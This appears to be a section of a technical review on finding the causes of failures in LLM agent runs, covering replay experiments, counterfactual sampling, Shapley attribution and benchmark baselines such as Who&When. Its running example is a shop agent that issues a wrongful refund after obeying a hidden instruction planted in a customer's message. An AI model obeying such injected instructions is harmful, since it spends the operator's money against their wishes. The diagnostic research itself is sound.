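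Pham and colleagues also tested 21 methods for locating the faulty service. Most of those that learned a graph and searched it for the cause did little better than choosing at random, though some graph-based methods did well on certain systems. Two of the best methods, BARO and NSigma, use no graph and look for the measurements that changed most after the failure. The study scored methods by Avg@5, which averages the chance of finding the true cause among the top one, two, three, four and five suspects. When processors were overloaded in the largest application, BARO scored 0.90, while random choice and a method combining PC with a standard ranking algorithm each scored 0.07.

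Buljić (2026), in *Does Graph Structure Earn Its Place in Microservice Root-Cause Analysis?*, tested the value of a graph more directly by training two versions of a neural network that differed only in whether they could use information from neighboring services. On new failures in familiar applications, the graph improved Avg@5 by just 0.005. The benchmark also injects faults into only five services per application. A method that used the identities of these services but no measurements scored 0.488, compared with 0.137 for random choice. On an unfamiliar application, its score fell to 0.192. High scores on such benchmarks can therefore partly reflect which services the researchers chose to break.

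Recording the connections works better than inferring them from statistics. *Retrofitting Service Dependency Discovery in Distributed Systems* (2025) tested tools that map which services depend on one another, and the tools found nearly all the expected links. On one of the harder applications, three tools had F1 scores between 0.83 and 0.89. But both these maps and the execution edges of an agent's run can leave out real influences. For example, two services on the same machine can slow each other down without ever communicating.

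### An attempt on agents' logs

Ma and colleagues tried to allow for hidden common causes in the logs of teams of agents. Their algorithm, CDC-MAS, turns information about the task, the settings and the course of the run into a list of numbers called a context vector. It then tests whether steps remain related when this vector is held fixed, and also uses the vector to choose the direction of each edge. They prove that with enough data the method recovers the true graph, assuming faithfulness and "contextual sufficiency". In effect, the second assumption replaces causal sufficiency with the requirement that the vector capture every common cause. A vector computed from the log can't capture a plan that left no trace there other than the steps it influenced.

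They tested the method on Who&When, the collection of 184 failures that Zhang and colleagues labeled by hand. It found the decisive step more often than the language-model judges that they used for comparison:

| Method | Correct step, automatically built agent teams | Correct step, hand-built agent teams |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Best language-model judge | 25.5% | 7.0% |
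| Ma and colleagues | 36.2% | 18.2% |

Accuracy on the automatically built teams fell to 22.3% without the context vector, so the vector helped. But the labels identify only the decisive step, and a method can find that step with a wrong graph. Ma and colleagues may have done so. At one stage they reverse every arrow in the data flow because, they argue, influence on performance runs in the opposite direction to information. Yet in their own example, an agent passes bad data to a second agent and causes it to fail, so the influence runs in the same direction as the data. Removing the reversal nonetheless lowered step accuracy by 8.1 percentage points. Who&When also contains only failed runs, so researchers can't use it to learn what distinguishes a failure from a success.

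Ma and colleagues also had GPT-4o repair 50 failed runs using the method's diagnoses, then reran each task from the repaired step. The success rate was 37.8%, compared with 15.4% without a repair and 18.3% after a random change. These results are stronger evidence that the diagnoses are useful, because they come from interventions. But they didn't test repairs based on a language-model judge's diagnoses, so the experiment doesn't show how much the causal graph contributed.

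## Testing a suspected cause by replaying the run

An investigator who can restart the agent can test whether the policy page or a hidden plan led to the refund. They restore the run to the moment before the agent read the policy page, force the agent to open the page in half of the replays, block the page in the other half, and compare the refund rates. Every replay starts from the same context, so any plan the agent had already written is the same in both groups and can't explain a difference in refund rates.

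### Five interventions on a restored run

Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, automates such experiments. To test step k, it restores the exact system prompt, tool schemas and full message history that the model received at that step. It then applies one of five interventions, runs the agent to the end K times, and scores each ending between 0 and 1.

| Intervention | Example in the refund run |
|---|---|
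| Redraw an action | Let the model choose again at event 4 from the same context |
| Force an action | Make the agent ask a manager instead of issuing the refund |
| Replace a tool's result | Return a policy page without its clause on exceptions |
| Edit the history | Delete the hidden instruction from the customer's message |
| Swap the model | Let a different model take over from event 4 |

Redrawing an action changes only the random draws. It measures how much the outcome depended on chance from that step onward. Shah's method for locating the responsible step relies on redrawing actions.

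The K endings are a sample, so the tool reports confidence intervals. If 15 of 50 replays end in a wrongful refund, the 95% interval for the refund rate runs from 19% to 44%.

The other interventions need a control group of replays with nothing changed. Suppose the agent issues a refund in 60% of replays with the hidden instruction and 30% without it. Deleting the instruction then lowers the refund rate by 30 percentage points. Comparing the replays without the instruction only to the original run, which ended in a refund, would overstate the effect as 70 points, because 40% of replays avoid the refund even with the instruction in place.

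*Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) used this kind of control in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At 172 decision points, the agent continued 16 times from its original action and 16 times from each of four alternatives. Zhang then repeated everything with new random draws, for a total of 27,520 continuations. In the second set, the confidence interval for an action's effect excluded zero at only 3 of the 172 points. The two sets agreed fairly well on the size of the effects (correlation 0.74) but much less on their ranking (0.33).

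For the refund run, 16 replays of each version of the message aren't enough, because the margin of error on the 30-point difference is roughly 33 points. With 50 replays of each, it is roughly 19 points.

### The last chance to prevent the failure

Redrawing a step also redraws every later choice. Suppose the agent issues a refund with probability 0.6 regardless of what it did earlier. If the investigator redraws the order lookup, 40% of the replays avoid the refund, even though the lookup has no effect on it. Redrawing the policy read or the refund request gives the same 40%. Redrawing the confirmation does not prevent the refund, because it has already been issued.

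Shah responds with a "point-of-commitment" rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here the rule correctly selects the refund request. If the log also contained the missing reasoning as a separate step, and the agent had said there that it would request the refund, redrawing the request alone would change nothing, so the rule would select the reasoning.

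The rule can mislead when the agent has a small chance of correcting its mistake at a later step. Suppose the agent can also cancel refunds, and in 10% of replays it notices the mistake while writing the confirmation and cancels the refund, though it didn't in the original run.

| Step redrawn | Share of replays that end in failure | Share rescued | What the original choice added |
|---|---|---|---|
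| Order lookup | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Policy read | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Refund request | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Confirmation | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With enough replays, the rule now selects the confirmation, which Shah considers an even worse step to blame than the refund call. Twenty replays typically produce 18 failures and 2 rescues. The tool calculates the interval with a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the observed results. About 12% of those samples contain no rescue (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), so a standard 95% interval includes zero and the rule selects the refund request. With 50 replays and 5 rescues, only 0.5% of the samples contain no rescue, so the interval excludes zero and the rule selects the confirmation.

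An unreliable scorer has the same effect. If a language model scores the endings and mistakes 5% of failures for successes, every late step appears to offer a small chance of rescuing the run. Shah prefers fixed scoring rules, such as checking the shop's database for a payment.

The rule therefore finds the last chance to prevent the failure, which is useful for deciding where to put a safeguard. The last column of the table is a better guide to what caused the failure. It shows how much the failure rate rises when a replay keeps the agent's original choice at each step instead of redrawing it. Each value is the next row's failure rate minus the current row's. The final row is subtracted from 1 because the original run failed. Keeping the refund request raises the rate from 0.54 to 0.90, by far the largest increase.

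### Failures that need two bad steps

These differences can also mislead if a failure requires two mistakes. Suppose the wrongful refund happens only if the agent both misreads the policy and skips an approval check, and each mistake has a probability of 0.3 when the investigator redraws that step. The failure rate then depends on which of the original mistakes the replay keeps:

| Original mistakes kept | Failure rate |
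|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Only the misreading | 0.30 |
| Only the skipped check | 0.30 |
| Both | 1 |

In the order of the run, the misreading raises the failure rate from 0.09 to 0.30, and the skipped check raises it from 0.30 to 1. The misreading therefore gets 0.21 of the responsibility and the skipped check gets 0.70, although the two are equally necessary. The point-of-commitment rule would select only the skipped check. The definition of a decisive error in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* would select only the misreading, because it picks the earliest step whose correction prevents the failure, and correcting the misreading usually does.

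The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, averages each step's contribution over all possible orders. Each mistake adds 0.21 if it comes first in the order and 0.70 if it comes second, so its share is:

(0.21 + 0.70)/2 = 0.455

The two shares add up to 0.91, which is the drop in the failure rate from 100% to 9% when both steps are redrawn. Shah tested Causal Agent Replay on this structure with a third, irrelevant step added. The tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two mistakes and about 0 for the third step, and the unrounded estimates added up to 0.909. Redrawing one step at a time overcounts, giving 0.91 for the first mistake, because the second is redrawn along with it, and 0.70 for the second.

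This test and Shah's test of the point-of-commitment rule both used synthetic models, with the causes and probabilities set in advance. The results show that the tool does the calculation correctly, but not that it can restore a real agent's state or find the cause of a real failure, where nobody knows the right answer.

Shapley values are also harder to apply to a real run. Later actions depend on earlier ones, so some of the required combinations make no sense. For example, keeping the original confirmation while redrawing the refund request could force the agent to quote a refund number that doesn't exist. A run of 20 steps also has more than a million combinations, so the tool samples orders at random and pairs each with its reverse.

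### Finding a cause by repairing it

An investigator can also correct a step, rather than redraw it, and see whether the run succeeds. *CausalFlow* does this for each step of a failed run except the last. A language model proposes three small corrections to the step, and the system reruns the later steps or predicts their result. If any of the corrections makes the run succeed, the system counts the step as causally responsible and keeps the successful correction that changes the least text.

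The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. The table compares it with Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes its whole answer and rewrites it.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Repaired by *CausalFlow* | Repair rate of Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math problems) | 330 | 173 (52.4%) | 2.9% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 488 | 201 (41.2%) | 80.3% |
| SealQA Hard (questions that need web searches) | 146 | 32 (21.9%) | 16.7% |
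| MedBrowseComp (medical questions that need browsing) | 335 | 149 (44.5%) | 3.8% |

Self-Refine did much better on the MBPP programs, although it made larger changes. MBPP is also the only benchmark where the researchers clearly tested repairs by running each program against its tests. For the others, a language model predicted or graded the result. When the researchers checked 30 repairs from each of the two search benchmarks by hand, they confirmed 91% and 86% of the cases they could judge. The MBPP counts contain an error, since the 523 passes and 488 failures add up to more than the stated total of 947.

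The prompts for proposing corrections included the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. The published prompts for Self-Refine don't include the answer. Without the answer, the share of proposed corrections that worked fell by 21 percentage points on SealQA Hard and by 6 on MedBrowseComp. The share barely changed on GSM8K and rose slightly on MBPP.

On GSM8K, some of the failures may have come from the method's requirement that the agent write its work as separate, labeled steps. Under this requirement, the agent solved 75.0% of the problems before repairs and 88.1% after them. The same model also solved 88.1% when it could answer freely.

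A successful correction does not by itself show that the original step caused the failure, because the rerun might have succeeded without it. *CausalFlow*'s score does not include control reruns in which the step stays the same. If each rerun has a 20% chance of succeeding without a correction, three reruns with ineffective corrections have a 49% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.8³).

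Zhang's study tested for this problem in 30 failed ALFWorld runs. It used a score, such as the model's confidence, to choose one of four positions in each run, and a first set of continuations to choose the best alternative action there. In a second set, that alternative succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often than the original action. But it succeeded only 3.3 points more often than an alternative chosen the same way at a random position, and the confidence interval for this difference included zero. A correction can therefore rescue a run even at a step chosen at random.

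### Holding tool results fixed

*EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) uses replays to test a different kind of graph, whose nodes are categories of error. An arrow from A to B means that errors of type A tend to cause errors of type B. The paper first looks for pairs in which A usually comes before B and B is more common in runs with A. A language model then rewrites the step containing error A to remove the error, the run continues from there, and another language-model call checks whether B still occurs.

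This test confirmed 12 of 13 candidate arrows on TRAIL, a collection of labeled agent failures, where the researchers could rerun the agent. One confirmed arrow leads from formatting errors to failures in handling context. On MAST, a collection of recorded conversations between agents, a language model had to simulate the continuation, and 11 of 23 arrows passed. In about 70% of those simulations, the checker couldn't determine what had happened to the second error.

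The standard for confirming an arrow from A to B was low. B had to disappear in more than 15% of the repaired runs, and a single usable run was enough. The repaired runs were also compared with the original log rather than with replays that left A in place. If B disappears in 20% of reruns by chance, the arrow can be confirmed even if A does not cause B.

Every replay also returned the original tool results, whatever the agent did after the correction. If the agent had looked up the wrong order, for example, a replay could correct the order number in the call, but the lookup would still return the wrong order's record. The agent might then issue the same refund, and the correction would seem to have no effect. The method therefore measures only the correction's direct effect and misses the indirect effect that passes through tool results. For an agent that acts mainly through tools, the indirect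 effect may be the larger one. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

Editing the agent's history creates a similar mismatch if the error has already changed the outside world. For example, an investigator might delete the refund from the history before event 5 while the shop's payment system still records it. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out that such a replay measures only the direct effect of what the agent sees. To measure the total effect, the investigator has to restart before the error or repair both the history and the outside state.

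### Restoring the original conditions

A replay is informative only if it restores the state the agent was in. A saved copy can appear to match that state and still fail to reproduce the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a test environment whose tools failed at random. They did this at 24 points, then continued from the copies with a fixed script instead of a language model. The restored states matched the saved ones exactly and the random number generator had the right seed, but the continuation still differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when they failed 20% of the time.

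The copies hadn't recorded the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers restored that position as well, every continuation matched. Only a separately executed reference run exposed the error. Comparing copies with one another wouldn't have revealed it, because five copies of the same state had always agreed. Comparing final results would have missed it too, because the script retried failed calls until they worked.

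Outputs are harder to reproduce when the model runs on a provider's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated four calls to a hosted model with identical requests and the same seed, and none gave the same output. Four calls is a very small sample, and the hosted service may have ignored the seed. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls were reproduced. Shah likewise found that a local model replays exactly when it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed. Causal Agent Replay can report how often a replayed action matches the original, but Shah gives no figure for it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no measured agreement rate for any of the other replay methods they discuss.

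Average results can be compared even if runs differ slightly, as long as the replays with and without the hidden instruction come from the same model under the same conditions. The randomness then widens the confidence intervals. Alternating the two versions keeps a change in the service halfway through the test from affecting one much more than the other. An exact replay matters for working out what one particular run would have done.

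If the provider has retired the model, the investigator can't estimate even the averages unless someone kept the weights. The investigator can test both versions of the message on a newer model, but the result describes only that model.

Tools with lasting effects are another obstacle. Fifty replays of event 4 with the real refund tool could pay out 4,000. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools, and the method doesn't cover real ones with side effects. A simulated tool can return the logged result if the agent repeats the original call. If the agent instead looks up a different order or writes to a manager, the log contains no result to return, so the investigator needs a working copy of the shop's systems or has to invent a reply.

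Stopping the replay before any tool runs avoids this. The system in *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps the run fixed up to one decision, edits only the context the model sees, and compares samples from the original and edited contexts. The shop could count how often the model requests a refund with and without the hidden instruction, and no money would move. The count wouldn't show whether the agent would later have noticed its mistake and canceled the refund.

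Missing reasoning can cause a less obvious error if the investigator restarts the refund run from the confirmation, because the lost reasoning may have been part of the model's context at that point. It is more reliable to restart before the unlogged reasoning and let the model write new reasoning and choose again. This tests the reasoning and the refund request together but can't separate their effects.

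The error can be large. In the earlier example, the refund rate was 0.9 with the hidden plan and 0.1 without it. If a failed run had the plan, redrawing the refund request with that plan still in the context would prevent 10% of refunds. If the plan is lost and the model writes a similar one only half the time, the same test would seem to prevent 50%. The refund request would look five times as important as it was, because the replay also redrew the plan.

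Replaying a run with an encrypted copy of the original reasoning works only if the investigator leaves the earlier text unchanged. If the investigator deletes a hidden instruction, the model has to write all the later reasoning again, because the old reasoning may still reflect that instruction. Editing the reasoning itself is a separate experiment that tests whether the written reasoning causes the action.

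### What this particular run would have done

Replays can show that deleting the hidden instruction lowers the refund rate from 60% to 30%, but not whether this customer would have received a refund without it. That depends on how the sampler uses the original run's random draws to choose a token.

Chatzi and colleagues use the Gumbel-max construction. For each possible token t, the sampler adds a random number Uₜ to the logarithm of the token's probability Dₜ, and selects the token with the highest total:

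T = argmaxₜ (log Dₜ + Uₜ)

The random numbers are drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, so each token is chosen with exactly its assigned probability. To test what would have happened with a different message, the program calculates new log probabilities and adds the same random numbers to them. It can recreate those numbers from the saved state of the random number generator at each position, so it doesn't have to store one for every token in the vocabulary.

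If nobody saved that state, an investigator can draw random numbers that are consistent with the text the model produced, using the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024). Many sets of numbers fit the same text, so the replay usually gives a probability rather than a definite answer. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which a log of messages and tool calls doesn't contain.

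Gumbel-max has counterfactual stability, which means the original token stays selected unless the change made some other token more likely relative to it. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a sampler selects A when the probabilities are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. If a change raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3, it still selects A.

The dart-and-segment sampler from the first section, which puts the most likely option first, lacks this property. The table below compares the two samplers, again treating the refund decision as a single draw.

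| Sampler | Refunded with the instruction: would also refund without it | Refused with the instruction: would refund without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 50% | 0% |
| Most likely option first | 0% | 75% |

Both samplers issue refunds in 30% of all runs without the instruction, since 0.6 × 0.5 and 0.4 × 0.75 both equal 0.3, so running more replays can't show which row is right. The operator may not have used Gumbel-max, even though it seems more reasonable because it would be strange if removing an attacker's instruction caused refunds. If the operator used the other sampler, the Gumbel-max answer doesn't describe the system that actually ran. Chatzi and colleagues also note that the stability guarantee can fail when sampling is limited to the most likely tokens, as it is in many samplers.

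Sharing random numbers also helps when comparing averages, where the choice of sampler doesn't bias the result. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses the same random numbers for two models, so less of the difference between their outputs comes from luck. With 16 pairs of replays in the refund example, sharing Gumbel noise would reduce the margin of error from about 33 percentage points to 22.

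Over a long run, the shared random numbers become misaligned. Each number is tied to a position in the text, so if the model's new reasoning is one token longer, every later number applies to a different word. Shah would like to use shared random numbers to isolate a step's direct effect, but leaves this for later work because the contexts diverge.

Even when the positions match, the same token can mean different things in different contexts. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical game in which an agent meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. In a second scene, with a lion, option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the token-level noise from the first scene makes option 2 more likely in the second, so a cautious agent would appear reckless.

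Their alternative first assigns each action a meaning, such as cautious or courageous, and carries that meaning over to the new situation. It doesn't need access to the model's internals. On a text-based game, short biographies and Reddit comments, it kept the meaning of the original action more consistently than the token-level method did. The method was designed to do this, so the result doesn't show that its answers are closer to what the agent would have done. In the refund run, the answer could also depend on the categories. A request for a manager's approval counts as a refusal if the categories are "refund" and "no refund", but may be grouped with the refund if they are "helpful" and "unhelpful".

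## Checking the reconstructed graph against simple baselines

A replay tests one suspected cause at a time, and few investigators have the resources to replay a run for every edge in its graph. Researchers therefore tend to judge a graph by how well it predicts something they can look up, such as whether the run failed or which step an expert blamed. A graph with wrong edges can still predict these well because it also encodes the run's length and each step's position.

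### How wrong edges can earn a high score

An analyst might blame the step that the most later steps depend on. Under the full-history assumption, step i of an n-step run, counting from 0, has i earlier sources and n − 1 − i later dependents, so ranking the steps by either number puts them in time order. If faults usually come early, the analyst will find many of them, but could have found the same ones from the order of the steps, without a graph. Zhao confirmed that ranking steps by their number of earlier sources exactly matched ranking them by position on 1,099 steps from Who&When, the collection of failures that experts labeled by hand.

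Run length causes a similar problem when researchers use a graph to predict failure. Longer runs have more edges, and in many collections they also fail more often, so the number of edges predicts failure regardless of which steps the edges connect.

The shop could make the same mistake. If the refund request is the next-to-last event in every wrongful refund, a tool that always names the next-to-last event as the cause will be right every time without reading the log.

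### Position in AgentTrace

*AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) builds a graph from the logs of a team of agents, traces it backward from the step where an error appeared, and ranks the earlier steps as possible root causes. Wang tested it on 550 synthetic failures in ten fields, including customer service. Each run had 8 to 15 steps and one planted bug. AgentTrace ranked the right step first in 94.9% of runs, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4 reading the whole log.

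The ranking combines five groups of features, and Wang also tested them separately:

| Features used | Root cause ranked first |
|---|---|
| Position | 87.3% |
| Structure, such as a step's number of edges | 34.5% |
| Position and structure | 92.4% |
| All five groups | 94.9% |

Wang planted 60% of the bugs at steps 2 and 3, 30% at steps 4 to 6 and 10% later. One of the paper's baselines always names the first step, and it scored only 3.6% because Wang planted none there. A baseline that always names step 2 or one that always names step 3 would have been a fairer comparison, since one of them must be right at least 30% of the time.

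No fixed step could be right more than 60% of the time, so the position features must contain more than a step number. The four features are a step's distance from the error and its depth, both measured in the graph, and its position counted from the start and from the end. The published formula scales all four from 0 to 1 and averages them, so the last two always cancel out. In a run that forms a single chain, the two graph measures also cancel out, and every step gets the same position score. The 87.3% result must therefore come from branches in the graph, from the way the program breaks ties, or from code that differs from the formula. This makes it hard to tell how much of the result depends on having a graph.

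Wang argues that the strength of position isn't only an artifact of the benchmark, because early planning and routing decisions in many deployed systems shape everything that follows, so early errors do more damage. That may be true, but this benchmark can't show it, because its author chose where to put the bugs. Who&When gives the argument some support, since 57% of the labeled faults in its runs by automatically built teams fall in the first third of the run.

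### When the last step is usually right

In other collections, the labels fall at the end of the run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. Most of the agents' failures were omissions, and the labels mark the point where the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human before finishing the job. On three sets of runs, always picking the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, while picking the step with the most unusual internal activations was right 31%, 53% and 12%.

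Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting a method's accuracy minus that of the best simple rule. On a random half of the runs, an analyst scores three rules, which always name the first, middle and last step respectively, and picks the best one. The analyst then scores that rule on the other half, so that the selection doesn't inflate its measured accuracy. By this measure, a method with 90% accuracy on the shop's runs would score −6 points.

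They applied the correction to 30 pairings of a method with a baseline. Six methods clearly beat their baseline, all of them when judging solutions to math problems rather than agents' runs. But some published systems that they did not run themselves beat the baseline on agents' runs, by a factor of up to 3.2.

### Run length in GRADE

Zhao's experiments with GRADE measure how much dependency edges add to a prediction based on run length. They cover 3,114 runs in six collections: two of customer-service agents, three of coding agents and one of web-browsing agents. The baseline is a simple statistical model (a logistic regression) that sees only the numbers of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. Zhao then adds four summaries of the edges, each divided by run length:

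- the number of edges
- the length of the longest chain
- the largest number of steps that rely directly on one step
- the largest number of earlier steps that one step relies on

Each score below is the chance that the model rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last two columns show the scores when the recovered edges are replaced with false ones.

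| Collection | Run length only | With recovered edges | With rewired edges | With a simple chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench (customer service) | 0.619 | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.618 |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 0.628 | 0.713 | 0.710 | 0.595 |
| SWE-Gym (coding) | 0.663 | 0.804 | 0.811 | 0.827 |
| OpenHands (coding) | 0.698 | 0.695 | 0.693 | 0.698 |
| tau2-bench (customer service) | 0.722 | 0.706 | 0.713 | 0.715 |
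| AgentRewardBench (web) | 0.765 | 0.756 | 0.761 | 0.754 |

The recovered edges improved prediction on the first three collections, but none of these gains is secure. The 600 SWE-agent runs cover only 35 tasks, so the model could do well by recognizing tasks from its training data. When Zhao kept all runs of a task on the same side of the split, the gain of 0.085 became a loss of 0.011. On SWE-Gym, the gain of 0.142 became a loss of 0.006 once the baseline could also use 1/n and log n, where n is the number of steps. The edges had mostly helped a simple model use run length more flexibly. The tau-bench gain remained after both changes, though it shrank from 0.046 to 0.028 with tasks kept together. When Zhao resampled the tasks to allow for chance in their selection, the gain's confidence interval included zero.

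### Rewiring the edges

Even if the reconstructed graph reliably outperformed run length, its edges might still connect the wrong steps. To test this, Zhao kept each step's number of earlier sources but picked the sources at random. In the refund run, the refund call would still have one source, but it might be the policy page instead of the order lookup. An investigator would draw a very different conclusion from that graph, so a good test should distinguish it from the reconstructed one.

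Zhao registered two predictions before running the test, and neither held. Zhao first predicted that the recovered edges would beat the rewired ones, but the average difference across the six collections was −0.0003, and no collection showed a reliable difference after correction for multiple tests. Zhao also predicted that the recovered edges would beat a simple chain, which links each step to the one before it, by more than 0.02 on most collections. They did so on two collections, and the chain did better on three.

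How far the recovered edges outperform random ones depends on what the random edges preserve. On tau-bench, Zhao also tried random edges that preserved only the total number, and these scored 0.614. Preserving each step's number of sources raised the score to 0.654, close to the 0.665 of the recovered edges. Most of the advantage over random edges therefore came from how many sources each step had. Zhao links every consequential database change in this collection to all earlier reads, so a change's number of sources is just the number of reads before it. According to Zhao, the graph from another method, EDGE, has been compared only with the weaker control, random graphs that have the same total number of edges.

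Zhao describes the null result as narrow. Two of the four summaries, the number of edges and the largest number of sources, can't change when every step keeps its number of sources, so the test could detect a difference only through the other two. The test also used only 25 rewired versions of each collection except tau-bench. With 25 versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/26, or about 0.038, which is above the strictest corrected threshold of about 0.008. But the p-values in those five collections ranged from 0.23 to 1, so more versions would probably not have changed the outcome.

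Real dependencies may still be useful for predicting failure. The recovered edges may have failed to beat the rewired ones because many of them were wrong. Observed edges record only shared access to a resource, and Zhao couldn't check the recovered edges directly because no large collection of agent runs has correct labels for reliance.

### Planted faults

Planting a fault gives the test a known correct answer, which natural failures lack. But the test is only fair if the method doesn't share the assumptions used to choose where to plant the fault.

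In *GraphTracer*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) draw an edge whenever an agent cites an earlier piece of information. To create training data, they corrupt information in successful runs and rerun the affected part. They mainly corrupt pieces that don't derive from anything earlier in the run, such as search results, and choose each with a probability proportional to its number of later citations. Their method for finding root causes also favors information that many later steps use, so it has an advantage on faults planted this way. In the refund run, the procedure would never corrupt the policy page unless the agent cited it. The agent is also unlikely to cite a hidden instruction, even if it obeys one.

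GraphTracer also does fairly well on Who&When, where the researchers didn't choose the fault locations. Removing the graphs lowered its accuracy, but the researchers didn't try rewired graphs, so the benefit could come from the graphs' general shape.

Spreading the faults evenly across steps would make position useless for locating them. With ten steps, always naming the same one would be right 10% of the time. Researchers can also vary how many later steps use the corrupted information. Who&When Pro, a larger successor to the original benchmark, has 12,326 labels. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that these come from replaying a run exactly up to some point and inserting one error, so the error's location is known. However, an inserted error may not resemble the ones that agents make on their own.

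### Held-out collections and task families

A pattern that reflects real causes should also be more likely to hold on unfamiliar tasks. Zhao trained the model on five collections and tested it on the sixth, then repeated the test with no training data from the sixth collection's task family. For example, when the test runs came from a coding agent, the training data contained no coding runs.

| Held-out collection | Run length only | Recovered edges | Rewired edges | Recovered, family withheld | Rewired, family withheld |
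|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench | 0.436 | 0.553 | 0.536 | 0.518 | 0.516 |
| SWE-agent | 0.624 | 0.691 | 0.689 | 0.633 | 0.636 |
| SWE-Gym | 0.359 | 0.590 | 0.481 | 0.343 | 0.379 |
| OpenHands | 0.699 | 0.696 | 0.697 | 0.698 | 0.699 |
| tau2-bench | 0.723 | 0.663 | 0.668 | 0.548 | 0.577 |
| AgentRewardBench | 0.766 | 0.643 | 0.594 | no change | no change |

The model using only run length did worse than guessing on tau-bench and SWE-Gym, because run length had the opposite relation to failure there from the one the model had learned elsewhere. With the recovered edges added, the model stayed above 0.5 on every collection. It also beat the rewired version by 0.028 on average and by 0.109 on SWE-Gym, which is the study's best evidence that it matters which steps the edges connect.

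The evidence weakened when Zhao withheld the whole family from training. On SWE-Gym the score fell from 0.590 to 0.343, and the rewired edges did better. No collection showed a reliable advantage for the recovered edges. The web collection is the only one in its family, so its training data didn't change. Withholding a family also leaves fewer runs to learn from, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the loss of similar tasks.

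The results also depended on the model. The edge summaries alone stayed above 0.5 on all six collections with the logistic regression, but with two models that were more flexible, they fell below 0.5 on two and four collections respectively.

### Who&When scores

Most methods for finding the faulty step report their accuracy on Who&When. Three experts labeled the original benchmark, dividing the logs among themselves. Each expert read their share, sometimes visiting the web pages that the agent had visited, and named the agent responsible for the failure, the faulty step and the reason. They discussed uncertain labels until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work.

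In 2025 Zhang and colleagues reported a best step accuracy of 14.2%, which GPT-4o reached by reading each log one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake it found. This figure averages results on automatically built and hand-built teams, with and without the correct answer to the task. Random choice averages 11.6% in the same paper, but the paper's random-choice value of 19.1% for the automatically built teams looks too high. Zhao calculated 11.9% for those teams' runs, which average fewer than nine steps.

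Later methods score much higher. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced CHIEF, in which a language model divides the run into subtasks and draws edges between subtasks, agents and steps. CHIEF then writes a standard for each subtask, searches backward through the subtasks that fell short, and judges whether each suspect step introduced the error or only passed it on. In the table, every method except the position rule had access to the correct answer.

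| Method | Automatically built teams | Hand-built team |
|---|---|---|
| Best position rule (first step; last step) | 15.9% | 12% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| CHIEF's graph alone | 24.6% | 19.0% |
| GraphTracer | 50.0% | 28.6% |
| CHIEF | 52.0% | 29.3% |
| FAMAS | 23.8% | 41.4% |

CHIEF and GraphTracer beat the position rules by a wide margin, so they must be using something in the logs besides step order. In CHIEF's tests, giving the model the graph without the later stages raised accuracy from 13.5% to 24.6% on the automatically built teams and from 5.2% to 19.0% on the hand-built one. None of the tests used a rewired graph, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the graph's edges and how much from organizing a long log into subtasks. The CHIEF paper also warns that the model may invent edges.

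The choice of language model affects CHIEF's accuracy about as much as its design does. On the automatically built teams, accuracy ranged from 32.5% with a Qwen model to 52.0% with DeepSeek-V3.2. *FALAT* (2026), which searches a graph of dependencies between steps, reports that without FALAT's method, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 38.8% on these teams and 18.9% on the hand-built one. Some of the progress since 2025 therefore comes from better models.

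CHIEF's results also don't include a test on held-out task families. CHIEF divides each task into subtasks using worked examples from GAIA and AssistantBench, the two benchmarks that supplied Who&When's tasks. The researchers excluded examples from the task being analyzed, but the remaining examples are still unusually similar to it.

Together, CHIEF's two scores amount to about 45% of all 184 failures. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports what appears to be the best overall result, 50.0%, for an existing method, CORRECT, combined with a filter that removes irrelevant details from the log. FAMAS has the best score in the table on the hand-built team, whose runs are longer. It reruns each task repeatedly and compares the results, using about eight times as many tokens as CHIEF.

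A prediction close to the right step can still be useful to a developer. *FALAT* identifies the exact step in 29.1% of the hand-built team's failures, and a step within five of it in 53.4%.

### Are the labels causal ground truth?

Who&When defines a decisive error by what would happen if someone corrected it, but the experts who labeled the errors judged this by reading the logs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that a label assigned this way can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that occurs alongside it. Many automated methods have the same weakness. For example, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a model assess whether a repair would have worked, and describes this as consistent with the experts' procedure. When several repairs seem sufficient, the method applies preset rules about responsibility. High accuracy on these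 labels therefore means a method agrees with the experts, who may have been wrong about what a correction would do.

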